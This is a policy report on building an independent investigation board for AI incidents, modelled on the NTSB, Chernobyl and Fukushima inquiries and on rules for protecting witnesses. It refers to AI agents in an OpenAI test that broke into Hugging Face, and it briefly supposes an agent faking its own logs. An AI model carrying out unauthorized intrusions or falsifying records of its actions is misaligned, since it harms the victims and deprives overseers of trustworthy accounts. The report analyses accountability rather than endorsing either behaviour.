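Even a legally protected investigator may have to ask the manufacturer how the machine works. The NTSB has only about 400 employees and covers ships, trains, pipelines and highways as well as aircraft, so after a crash it invites organizations with useful knowledge to join the investigation as parties, an arrangement it calls the party system. The parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration always takes part, while lawyers and insurers may not. The parties' engineers work in groups led by NTSB staff and help establish the facts. The board then writes the analysis and decides the cause without them.

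Including the parties speeds up the investigation, because the people who designed an engine can interpret its wreckage faster than anyone else. The parties also watch one another. If a manufacturer blames the pilots, the pilots' union has its own experts on the investigation to check that claim. The weakness is that any party may be a defendant in a lawsuit about the same crash.

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators suspected that hot fuel vapor in the center tank had ignited. Air-conditioning equipment under the tank heated it, and the NTSB ran test flights to measure how hot the tank became. Boeing had studied the heating of the same tank around 1980, for a military version of the 747, but did not give the study to the NTSB until 1999.

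Boeing said that the people helping with the crash investigation had not known about work done in its military division. That is possible in such a large company, but a board that depends on a party to search its own archives can't easily tell whether the party forgot a document or concealed it. Investigators would have learned much sooner from the study that Boeing knew the tank got hot, though the study would not have identified the spark that set off the explosion.

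The NTSB asked the research organization RAND to review its methods. In its report, *Safety in the Skies* (1999), RAND warned that the party system could be unreliable in complex accidents where the manufacturer had a lot of money at stake. It also found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and short of training in newer technology. RAND recommended keeping the party system but bringing in more experts from universities and government laboratories who had no stake in the outcome.

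The NTSB can also remove a party that misbehaves. After a fatal crash in California in March 2018 involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla published data about the crash and blamed the driver during the investigation. The NTSB revoked Tesla's status as a party, and criticized both the driver and Tesla's design in its report two years later. Companies have reason to avoid removal because a party learns early what went wrong with its product.

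A version of this system could work for AI. After the Hugging Face attack, a board could have made OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal, the cloud company whose customer's program the agents used, parties to the investigation. Hugging Face had its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI. But there was no equivalent of the pilots' union, an expert body that could argue with the developer about how its model behaved. The board would have had to do that itself or pay independent researchers to do it.

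### How AI companies gain influence

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry could capture its regulators. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. Seven described deference to people with high status, which resembles the cultural capture that James Kwak found among bank regulators.

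These are the opinions of 17 people, and they don't show how often such influence has changed a decision. There is better evidence that companies try to influence decisions. In 2023 Time magazine published a document in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. The argument may have been sound, and companies are entitled to make it. In 2025 a group called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million for elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and that choice may discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI safety laws.

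An AI investigation agency would probably be most vulnerable to capture through its staff. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight to private companies, and that most of the people who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. A young investigator would know that the company whose logs she was reading could later hire her at several times her salary. NISA's officials were in the same position with the power companies, but Japan had several power companies, and universities trained nuclear engineers without their help.

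Academics can have ties to the industry too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A grant doesn't make a professor dishonest, but a board that followed RAND's advice to turn to universities for neutral experts would have to ask those experts about their grants.

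Today's outside evaluators need the companies' permission to work. METR's researchers worried about losing future invitations when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR also relies on the companies it assesses for early access to their models. A board could reduce this pressure by inviting outside researchers itself.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has a similar problem. It tests models under voluntary agreements. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objected that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that its evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of the industry.

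Some of this is unfair to CAISI. A testing center has to talk to developers, and a friendly tone may have helped it reach five agreements. But there would be a problem if Congress had CAISI investigate accidents, because a harsh report about one developer could make the other four less willing to share their next models. CAISI may also have tested the model that caused the accident, and a good investigator would then have to ask what those tests had missed. CAISI should be a party to such an investigation, as the Federal Aviation Administration is after a crash, but should not lead it.

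### The cost of keeping experts out

Banning anyone who has worked for an AI company would make the board easier to fool, though it would be the simplest response to all these ties. NISA had trouble arguing with TEPCO partly because TEPCO's engineers knew more, and the CSRB's harshest report came from a board with many members from industry. An investigator who has never trained a model may not know that a certain log should exist, and nobody at the company has to mention it.

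Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire people with the necessary expertise. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million in public money, recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind by offering salaries well above the usual civil service rates and work they wanted to do. The institute still needs companies' consent to access unreleased models because it lacks the legal power to require access.

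A board could hire former company staff but require them to sell any shares in AI developers before starting and to stay out of cases involving a recent employer. Selling could cost them a lot, since much of the pay at these companies comes as shares. US tax law already lets federal officials postpone the tax on investments they have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest. That would help, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell at all.

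Current employees of AI companies would have a conflict of interest in nearly every investigation. If an engineer from Google had read OpenAI's transcripts in August 2026, she would have learned a good deal about how a competitor trains its agents. Adkins could step aside from one review of Microsoft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them compete with one another. Employees of rival companies could explain general methods to the board without seeing the evidence.

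The hardest rule to set is how soon investigators who leave may join an AI company. A five-year ban on joining any AI company would remove the temptation to please a future employer, but few good researchers would take a job that shut them out of most of their field. A ban of a year or two, limited to companies the person had investigated, would deter fewer of them. Some investigators would still go easy on a company they hoped to join later, so the board should have at least two people analyze the most important evidence separately, and should keep every analysis on file.

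## Rules on blame, testimony and liability

Even independent investigators need witnesses to tell them what happened. The logs can show that OpenAI's on-call staff advised continuing the test after the June 27 alert, but only those employees know what they thought the alert meant and why they weren't more worried. An employee who explains this honestly may be giving evidence against herself. Countries have adopted several rules to make honest testimony safer, and people tend to call all of them "no blame".

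### Four rules under one name

The mildest rule excludes fault-finding from the investigators' mandate. Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for accident investigations, states: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." This only sets the investigation's purpose, so investigators can still write that a pilot made a mistake. NTSB reports often do, because a mistake can be a cause. A prosecutor can then read the report and charge the pilot.

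By law, nobody may use an NTSB report or the CSB's conclusions as evidence in a civil action for damages. Victims' families can still sue, but they have to prove the cause with their own experts. The NTSB interprets its ban narrowly, applying it to the board's own report, which includes the statement of probable cause, but not to the factual reports that individual investigators write, which a jury may see.

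Both statutes mention only suits for damages. If Congress copied that wording for AI, the law would not clearly stop Alabama from citing the board's conclusions in a consumer protection case seeking penalties rather than damages. The rule protects witnesses even less than it protects companies, because it covers the report but not their statements. The NTSB routinely publishes interview transcripts, so an engineer's account of her own mistake can end up online.

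Protecting testimony means keeping a witness's statements confidential, barring others from using them against her, or both. Annex 13 calls for countries to protect such statements, but lets a designated authority release them if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. An investigator therefore can't honestly promise complete secrecy.

Immunity protects a witness from some or all of the risk of prosecution. It matters in the United States because a subpoena can force a witness to appear, but the Constitution lets her refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate her. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government can make her answer if it does not use her testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against her. Prosecutors may still charge her using evidence from other sources, though it can be difficult to prove that the evidence did not come from her testimony.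 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under such immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses.

The table applies each rule, on its own, to an employee who tells investigators why she advised that the test could continue.

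| Rule | Would the interview stay confidential? | Could others use it against her? | Could a prosecutor still charge her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate that excludes fault-finding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inadmissibility rule, as in the NTSB's statute | No | Yes, because the rule covers the board's report | Yes |
| Protected testimony | Usually, unless a court or other authority orders its release | Only under the law's exceptions | Yes, with other evidence |
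| Immunity for compelled testimony | Not necessarily | Not in a criminal case against her | Yes, but only with evidence not derived from the interview |

### Chernobyl

Investigators who have no reason to blame anyone can still blame the wrong people if their evidence comes from someone who does. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. That August, a Soviet delegation presented its explanation at an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) based its first report on this account. The report mentioned flaws in the reactor but mainly blamed operators for breaking rules. The next year, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer to ten years each in a labor camp.

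INSAG revised its explanation in 1992, after Soviet specialists had reexamined the accident, and moved the emphasis to the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going, so the reaction can speed up when the water boils away. The control rods also had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there. Soviet engineers had observed this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it.

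INSAG also retracted some of its accusations. It had written in 1986 that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at very low power, but it now accepted that no such rule had existed. It still criticized the operators for departing from the test plan and withdrawing too many control rods. But the operators had not known that the shutdown button could make things worse. INSAG now described a poor safety culture that extended to the designers and the regulator.

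INSAG was an advisory group that could not punish anyone, so a formal rule against fault-finding would have changed little. INSAG needed evidence from someone other than the state that had designed the reactor. An AI board that had only a developer's account would have a similar problem, and the developer might find it convenient to blame a careless engineer or a "rogue" model.

### The Yoshida interviews

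Masao Yoshida, the manager of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, spoke to the Hatamura committee in confidence for about 28 hours in 2011. He later asked the government in writing not to release the transcript, partly because he worried that readers would take errors in his memory for established facts. He died in July 2013.

In May 2014 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported, based on a leaked copy of the transcript, that about 90 percent of the workers on site had violated Yoshida's orders by leaving for a neighboring plant on March 15, 2011. Other newspapers then obtained the transcript and disputed this. Yoshida had said that he meant people to shelter somewhere nearby with less radiation, and that in hindsight going to the other plant had been the right thing to do. His instruction may not have reached the workers as he intended it.

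On September 11, 2014, the government published the transcript, reasoning that the selective reports had already caused the misunderstanding Yoshida feared. Asahi retracted its article the same day.

The Hatamura committee had no statutory basis, so its witnesses relied on a promise that the government could later reconsider. The leak did the most harm to plant workers who had not given the interview, because newspapers around the world reported that they had run away. But the later publication of the whole transcript corrected that false story and gave the public a detailed account from the person who had been in charge of the plant. A law could allow testimony to be released after a fixed number of years, or earlier if the witness agrees or a leak has misled the public. Too much secrecy is also a risk. The National Diet Library refused to let Japan's nuclear regulator see the testimony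 that operators had given to NAIIC.

### The TEPCO cases

None of Japan's Fukushima inquiries prevented anyone from going to court. A group of residents filed a criminal complaint in June 2012, while NAIIC and the Hatamura committee were still finishing their work. Prosecutors charged no one, but a citizens' panel that reviews such decisions voted twice for prosecution. In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers indicted TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*.

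The three men were charged with professional negligence causing death and injury. Most of the 44 people whose deaths the case covered were sick or elderly and died after the authorities evacuated them, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's summary, the accusation was that the men had a duty to protect the plant against a tsunami higher than the 10-meter-high ground it stood on.

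The executives' lawyers and their accusers disagreed about whether such a tsunami was foreseeable. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the coast, and in 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that warning to calculate the figure of 15.7 meters. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in 2019 because it doubted that the warning was reliable enough to require action. An appeals court agreed in 2023. Newsday reported that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto in March 2025, finding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The case against Katsumata had ended with his death. According to The Japan Times (2025), the acquittals became final on March 11, 2025, fourteen years after the tsunami, and no one else faced a criminal trial over the accident.

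TEPCO's shareholders had meanwhile sued five former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.3 trillion yen, about $94 billion. It cleared the fifth, Akio Komori, a former director of the plant (Fortune, 2022). The presiding judge said that the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility" (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The same court had acquitted three of the four in 2019. The second case had different judges and a different standard of proof, and its judges took the earthquake panel's warning much more seriously.

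On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court canceled the award and dismissed all the shareholders' claims, which had by then grown to 23.4 trillion yen. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily. Their lead lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, called the decision "a ruling that will lead to future serious nuclear accidents", as quoted by Taipei Times (2025). He meant that executives who escape liability have less reason to take precautions such as building sea walls.

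Evacuees have had more success suing the company itself. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for the damage its reactor causes even if nobody can prove negligence. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 evacuees but did not hold the government responsible, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The court followed a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act.

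NAIIC called the accident man-made, while the criminal courts acquitted everyone. These conclusions can be reconciled because a criminal court decides whether a particular person could foresee a particular danger clearly enough to deserve punishment for ignoring it, and it resolves serious doubts in the defendant's favor. NAIIC could point to a weak regulator and an unanswered warning without deciding whether Muto was a criminal. If Japan had relied only on the criminal trial, the official explanation would have been that the tsunami was unforeseeable, which would have given the operators of other plants little reason to change.

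The trial was still useful. According to CNIC, TEPCO employees and seismologists testified in open court that the company had delayed tsunami defenses that its own staff had requested and a management committee had approved. They testified years after the four inquiries had published their reports. This is evidence that engineers can be persuaded to talk outside a safety investigation, although these witnesses were not on trial themselves.

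The system for paying evacuees also reduces the conflict between learning from an accident and compensating its victims. A victim who has to prove negligence can use an engineer's candid statements to win damages, but if the operator must pay regardless of fault, the victim needs to prove only the damage and what caused it. A law that made AI developers pay for break-ins by their agents, without proof of fault, would make it less risky to speak candidly to investigators, though it would not reduce the risk of criminal charges.

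### Safe space in Britain

England has gone further than the United States in protecting what witnesses say about accidents in hospitals. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began work in October 2023 with a statutory "safe space". It can require a nurse to answer questions, but it generally may not tell her employer, the police, or the patient's family what she said. Lying to the investigators or obstructing them is an offense, and they may use protected material to prove it. They may also use it to warn people who can address a serious and continuing danger to patients.

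Anyone else who wants the material must ask the High Court, which must decide whether the interests of justice outweigh the harm to safety and the risk of deterring future witnesses. The safe space covers only what the investigators hold. The hospital's own records remain as available to patients and courts as before, so a surgeon can't hide a chart by giving it to HSSIB.

The charity Action against Medical Accidents opposed the safe space because investigators could learn how a patient was harmed and not tell the family. English hospitals already have a legal duty to tell patients when something has gone seriously wrong, but a hospital can disclose only what it knows, and a nurse may tell investigators things she never told her manager. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them.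 Even with a legal barrier between the two staffs, a nurse might reasonably wonder whether the Commission's inspectors would read her interview.

The best test of how British judges apply this kind of protection followed a crash at the Shoreham air show in August 2015, when an old fighter jet hit a road and killed 11 people. The pilot survived and spoke to the air accident investigators. The police asked the High Court for his statements, film from cockpit cameras, and the investigators' test results. In 2016 the court gave them only the film. It reasoned that pilots would stop talking to investigators if their statements went to the police, but that what the film showed didn't depend on what anyone said.

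Prosecutors used the film and their own experts to put the pilot on trial for manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019. In 2022 a coroner, applying a lower standard of proof than a criminal jury, concluded that the 11 victims had been unlawfully killed. Protecting the statements did not prevent either proceeding. It may have made the cases harder to prove, but nobody can check because the statements remain confidential.

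### Does protection make people talk?

There is little research on the intuitive claim that protected witnesses are more candid. Nobody has randomly given immunity to some accident witnesses and compared what they said with what the others said. Most studies count voluntary reports, which differ from answers to an investigator's questions.

In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and stopped punishing controllers for what they reported. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the state air traffic company, wrote that reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. Mistakes can't have increased 65-fold, so controllers must have begun reporting things they had kept to themselves. But the same law made it an offense not to report, so the protections can't explain the whole increase.

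Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) separated the two influences better in *Coerced Confessions*. They studied a US program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to confess if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, and also if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement action. The finding suggests that protection works best when people expect someone to find out anyway. But the study covered companies, and an engineer deciding how much to tell an investigator has more personal reasons to be afraid.

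Research on doctors gives some reason to doubt that legal protection makes people more open about errors. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada and reported in 2006 that attitudes to telling patients about errors were similar in the two countries, even though Canadian doctors are much less likely to be sued. Shame and the fear of losing colleagues' respect may keep doctors quiet whatever the law says, and a rule about evidence can't do much about either.

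Firmer evidence shows that the threat of prosecution can silence people. In June 1999 a gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, and the fire killed three young people. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and several employees of the pipeline company, including some who had worked in its control room, refused to answer the NTSB's questions because their answers might incriminate them. The prosecutors had grounds to investigate, and the company and several employees later pleaded guilty to crimes. But the board did not publish its report until October 2002, so other pipeline operators waited more than three years for a full explanation.

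On this evidence, protection probably makes witnesses more candid when they mainly fear legal punishment, and probably does much less when they mainly fear embarrassment or dismissal. An AI engineer might fear all three. She works in a small field where news about her will spread, and her employer can end her access to valuable shares.

### Victims and prosecutors

People who have suffered harm may want someone to answer for it in public, as well as lessons for next time, and a confidential interview can look like a favor to the person who hurt them. Prosecutors object that promising not to use a witness's testimony against them, just to get an explanation quickly, can ruin a case that takes years to build, as it did in the prosecution of Oliver North.

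The usual reply is that police and prosecutors can run a parallel inquiry and gather their own evidence. The Shoreham case shows that this can work, and parts of it should be easier with AI because the police can have their own copies of the logs. A prosecutor could read the June 27 alert and the advice that followed without knowing what the employee told the board.

The reply is weaker when the important evidence is what someone was thinking. No log records whether a manager understood a warning and decided to ignore it, which a prosecutor must show to prove recklessness. The reply also holds only if the parallel inquiry is competent. A county prosecutor with three lawyers is unlikely to reconstruct what 1,200 agents did over five days. The board can still withhold the interviews, but it should share its technical work, such as a timeline of the attack, as well as the raw records, so that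 others don't have to repeat months of analysis.

Supporters of protection should admit that some guilty people will still escape because the only proof against them was a protected statement. Without the protection, though, those people would probably have said nothing, and the prosecutor would have been no better off.

### Alabama's request for names

On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken state and federal law. They demanded that OpenAI protect employees from "any adverse action" for whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also told the company to preserve its records and warned that a court could punish it for losing them.

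Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued its own subpoena on August 20. Request 8 of the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) required OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent "who has raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of "any model testing". Identifying a person meant supplying contact details, including a home or business address. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out that Request 8 has no date limit and is not confined to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Request 9 sought every document about those people's concerns, and Request 1 sought the names of everyone involved in the test or the intrusion.

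There are legitimate reasons to ask. People who warned about a danger are good witnesses, and their warnings show what the company knew. The Next Web also argued that the request fits the letter's demand to protect whistleblowers, presumably because a state that knows who complained can check whether the company later fired them.

But OpenAI has to draw up the list before Alabama can read it, so an engineer who had quietly told one manager that a test looked unsafe might now find her name in a file compiled by the general counsel's office. None of the sixteen requests limits what the state may do with the names. The next engineer with a concern may not raise it, or may raise it only in conversation. Alabama could reasonably ask first for the complaints with the names removed, and then request the names behind those that mattered to its case.

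The state may also find it hard to get the openness it wants. Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel who signed the subpoena, said on CBS News in September that she hoped OpenAI would say "here's what we did wrong, here's what didn't work". She added that the state had not received everything it sought and would decide later whether to take further legal action (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Any lawyer would advise OpenAI to be careful about making such admissions to an office that may sue it. Robertson was also running to be the next attorney general, as she had every right to do, and a company might suspect that its admissions would appear in her campaign.

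OpenAI did admit some things publicly. After Alabama announced the subpoena, KQ2 (2026) quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". In that sentence he named nobody and described a mistake that any AI company might make. An explanation of why a particular team restarted the tests on July 7 would help other developers more, but it would also be riskier for the people giving it.

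Robertson rightly argued that state attorneys general can act faster than Congress. Alabama served its subpoena about a month after OpenAI admitted to the attack. The law creating a new board would have to settle how the board's investigations coexist with those of the states. If Congress created the board, it could forbid states to demand the board's interviews or the names of people who had spoken to it. A California law creating the board could not bind Alabama in this way.

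### Whom to protect, and from what

Employees who raised concerns before an incident need the strongest protection. The board should keep their names confidential, and the law should prohibit a company from trying to find out who spoke to investigators. Under the NTSB's rules, a witness may bring one representative to an interview. If that representative is the company's lawyer, management may learn everything the witness says. An AI board should therefore let witnesses bring a lawyer who works only for them, and pay for one if necessary.

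The engineers who made the decisions, such as the staff on call on June 27, need a different kind of protection. The law should keep their interviews confidential and bar their use in criminal cases, civil suits and dismissals. Prosecutors should still be able to use evidence from the logs to charge them. If an engineer still refuses to answer, the board could ask the Justice Department to approve immunity for that interview. The department could refuse if it was building a case against the engineer. Requiring approval would slow the board down but avoid accidental amnesties like North's.

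It is harder to decide how far to protect executives' testimony, because they have the most to hide and much of what they know is about why the company took a risk. Their interviews should have the same protection as engineers' interviews, while their emails, memos and risk assessments stay open to everyone with a subpoena. Giving executives less protection would be popular, but the board would then hear from the people who saw the alerts and not from those who had decided how many staff would watch for them. The board should be much more reluctant to seek immunity for executives than for engineers, because spoiling an executive's prosecution would do the most harm.

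The company needs very little protection. Under American law, a corporation has no right to refuse to give evidence that might incriminate it. Its records should remain available to courts and regulators even after it has given them to the board, as hospital records do in England. Anyone should be able to use the facts in the report, but the board's conclusions about the cause should be inadmissible against the company, both in suits for damages and in actions like Alabama's. Otherwise the company's lawyers would fight over the report's wording, and the board might soften it to avoid the fight.

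A person should lose this protection for some acts, most clearly for destroying or altering logs to keep them from investigators. Destroying records shouldn't be enough by itself, because the reason matters. Alabama told OpenAI to name whoever was responsible for destroying any relevant document, with the date, manner and reason. That is a fair demand, but an engineer who wiped a compromised server to stop an attack should keep her protection. Someone who deletes transcripts after learning that investigators want them should lose it. If an agent faked its own logs, an employee should lose protection only if she knew and kept quiet.

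Witnesses who deliberately lie to the board, or who threaten or punish another witness, should also lose protection. Those who make an honest mistake, such as the one TEPCO's panel of lawyers attributed to the manager who misled NAIIC, should keep it. If a false statement alone were enough to lose protection, witnesses would say they didn't remember whenever they were unsure.

European aviation law also withdraws protection from people who report their own mistakes if they showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk. This exception is understandable but would be a bad one to copy for AI, because lawyers already disagree about whether running a hacking model without its usual safeguards is reckless. The employee who advised that the test could continue could not know in advance whether her interview was protected. Exceptions for lying or deleting files avoid this problem, because she would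 know if she was doing either. A prosecutor who thinks she was reckless could still try to prove it from other evidence.

A judge should decide whether a witness has lost protection, after hearing from that witness. If the board decided instead, its investigators would have to accuse the people they were interviewing.

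## What happens to the recommendations

The NTSB and the CSB can't order anyone to act on what their investigators learn, so they address each recommendation to a named organization, ask for a written answer, and publish what the organization does. An organization can still ignore the advice, but its critics can quote the recommendation after the next accident.

### The duty to answer

Federal law requires a few senior officials to reply to the recommendations. The table compares their duty to the NTSB, under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, with the equivalent duty in the CSB's statute.

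| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and railroad regulators | The head of EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days |
| If the answer is yes | The Secretary must propose a timetable | The agency must explain any departure from the board's timetable |
| If the answer is no, or only in part | The Secretary must give reasons | The agency must give reasons |
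| Reporting | The board puts recommendations and answers in a free online database, and the Secretary reports to Congress each year on unfinished or refused airline recommendations | The board reports to the president and Congress each year on what the agencies have done |

Neither law requires manufacturers, trade associations or the Defense Department to respond. The CSB treats 270 days without a reply as an unacceptable response, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network. That rating appears on a government website, but the board can do little else to a company that doesn't reply.

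The duty also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The NTSB asked the FAA to alert its inspectors to the risks when an airline goes through a merger, a bankruptcy or heavy staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had told its staff about the accident in a daily bulletin. The NTSB pointed out that the bulletin came out before the recommendation and did not emphasize the guidance on those risks. The FAA planned no further action, so in 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. Because the law requires reasons, anyone can read both sides' arguments and judge them.

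### What the acceptance figures show

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, a success rate of 90 percent. The agency's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives 67 and 9 for the same year, a rate of 88 percent, without explaining the difference.

This rate leaves out many refusals. When a recipient says no, the board often keeps the recommendation open in the hope that the recipient will change its mind. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to transportation agencies and the Coast Guard, built up over years, were open with an unacceptable response. The same agencies completed only 36 recommendations during 2025. The FAA completed nine, refused six for good, and still had 60 open with an unacceptable response at the end of the year.

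Since it opened, the CSB has issued 1,061 recommendations and closed 932 of them, or 88 percent. Some were closed without acceptable action. CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* from January 2017 shows that 523 of the 599 recommendations closed by then had led to action the board accepted, 23 had ended in refusal or silence, and the rest no longer applied or had been reconsidered or replaced. If those proportions still hold, a little over three quarters of all CSB recommendations have led to acceptable action.

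"Closed, acceptable" means the recipient reported doing what the board asked and the board was satisfied. Sometimes this is good evidence of a real change. For example, after a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer changed its maintenance manual, which any mechanic can check, to require replacing a small lock ring whenever mechanics disassemble the part it secures.

In other cases, closing a recommendation proves much less. In May 2026, the CSB asked the Corn Refiners Association to tell its members about an explosion at a plant that made food coloring and ask them to update their safety data sheets. The association did so and the CSB closed the recommendation, but this doesn't show that any member updated its sheets. Harder requests can stay open for decades. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists a change to the International Fire Code, proposed in March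 2003, as still open, with a response the board considers acceptable.

The status also doesn't show whether a change prevented accidents. In a set of definitions from 2008, the NTSB stated that it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. The CSB does periodically check whether recipients still follow its major closed recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. A board can also achieve a high acceptance rate by recommending only what recipients were going to do anyway.

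### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the surrounding airspace that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report came a year after the crash, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

One of the 50 repeated a recommendation the NTSB had made since 2008, to require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. The FAA had never required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. Aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In. In an NTSB simulation of the collision, ADS-B In warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact.

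Congress then tried to require what the FAA had not, through a bill called the ROTOR Act. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, with the Pentagon's support. The Pentagon withdrew that support days before the House voted in February, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", and the bill fell one vote short, as CBS News reported.

House committees had their own bill, the ALERT Act. On February 26, the NTSB (2026) told them in a public letter that it could not support the bill, which did not require ADS-B In and only partly met other recommendations. It also published a side-by-side comparison of its recommendations and the bill. The committees' leaders met with the board over several weeks and rewrote the text. In late March, the NTSB confirmed in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would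 address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes aviation bill aimed at preventing repeat of Potomac midair collision*. The victims' families still did not endorse it because they wanted firmer deadlines (DLA Piper, 2026).

The two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills. In July, the board's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the dangers (Homendy, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). On December 7, 2026, four committees agreed on a final text, again called the ROTOR Act. It requires ADS-B In by 2031 (Blair, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*, 2026). It also narrows the exception that had let military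 aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Special high-security missions remain exempt. As of December 7, Congress had not voted on the text, but its sponsors expected to attach it to a large year-end bill (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

The committees rewrote their bill within a month of the NTSB's letter, though the board had no vote on it. The published comparison probably helped, because it made it hard to claim that the first version carried out the board's advice. But the board had recommended ADS-B In for 17 years before the collision without success. Congress acted only after 67 people died and their families made repeated trips to the Capitol. If the bill passes, its deadline will come 23 years after the board first made the recommendation.

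The Pentagon's objection may have had some merit. The NTSB doesn't have to fund its recommendations or weigh them against other uses of the money, but regulators and legislatures do. They can be right to refuse a recommendation if they have good reasons.

### NAIIC's seven recommendations

NAIIC addressed its recommendations to the Diet, and asked it to draw up a plan for carrying them out and to publish its progress.

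| What NAIIC asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A permanent Diet committee to oversee the nuclear regulator, with expert advisers | Partly done. The lower house set up a special committee in 2013 and gave it outside advisers in 2017, but a special committee is not permanent |
| Clearer responsibilities in a nuclear emergency | Partly done. Towns within about 30 kilometers of a plant must now plan for evacuation, but the regulator does not have to approve their plans before a reactor starts |
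| Long-term government responsibility for residents' health and for decontamination | Partly done. The national government organized decontamination and helped pay for health checks, which Fukushima Prefecture runs |
| Closer monitoring of the power companies, and rules for their dealings with government | Partly done. The state took control of TEPCO, and the industry created a body to review its own plants |
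| A new regulator that is independent, open and expert | Mostly done, through the NRA |
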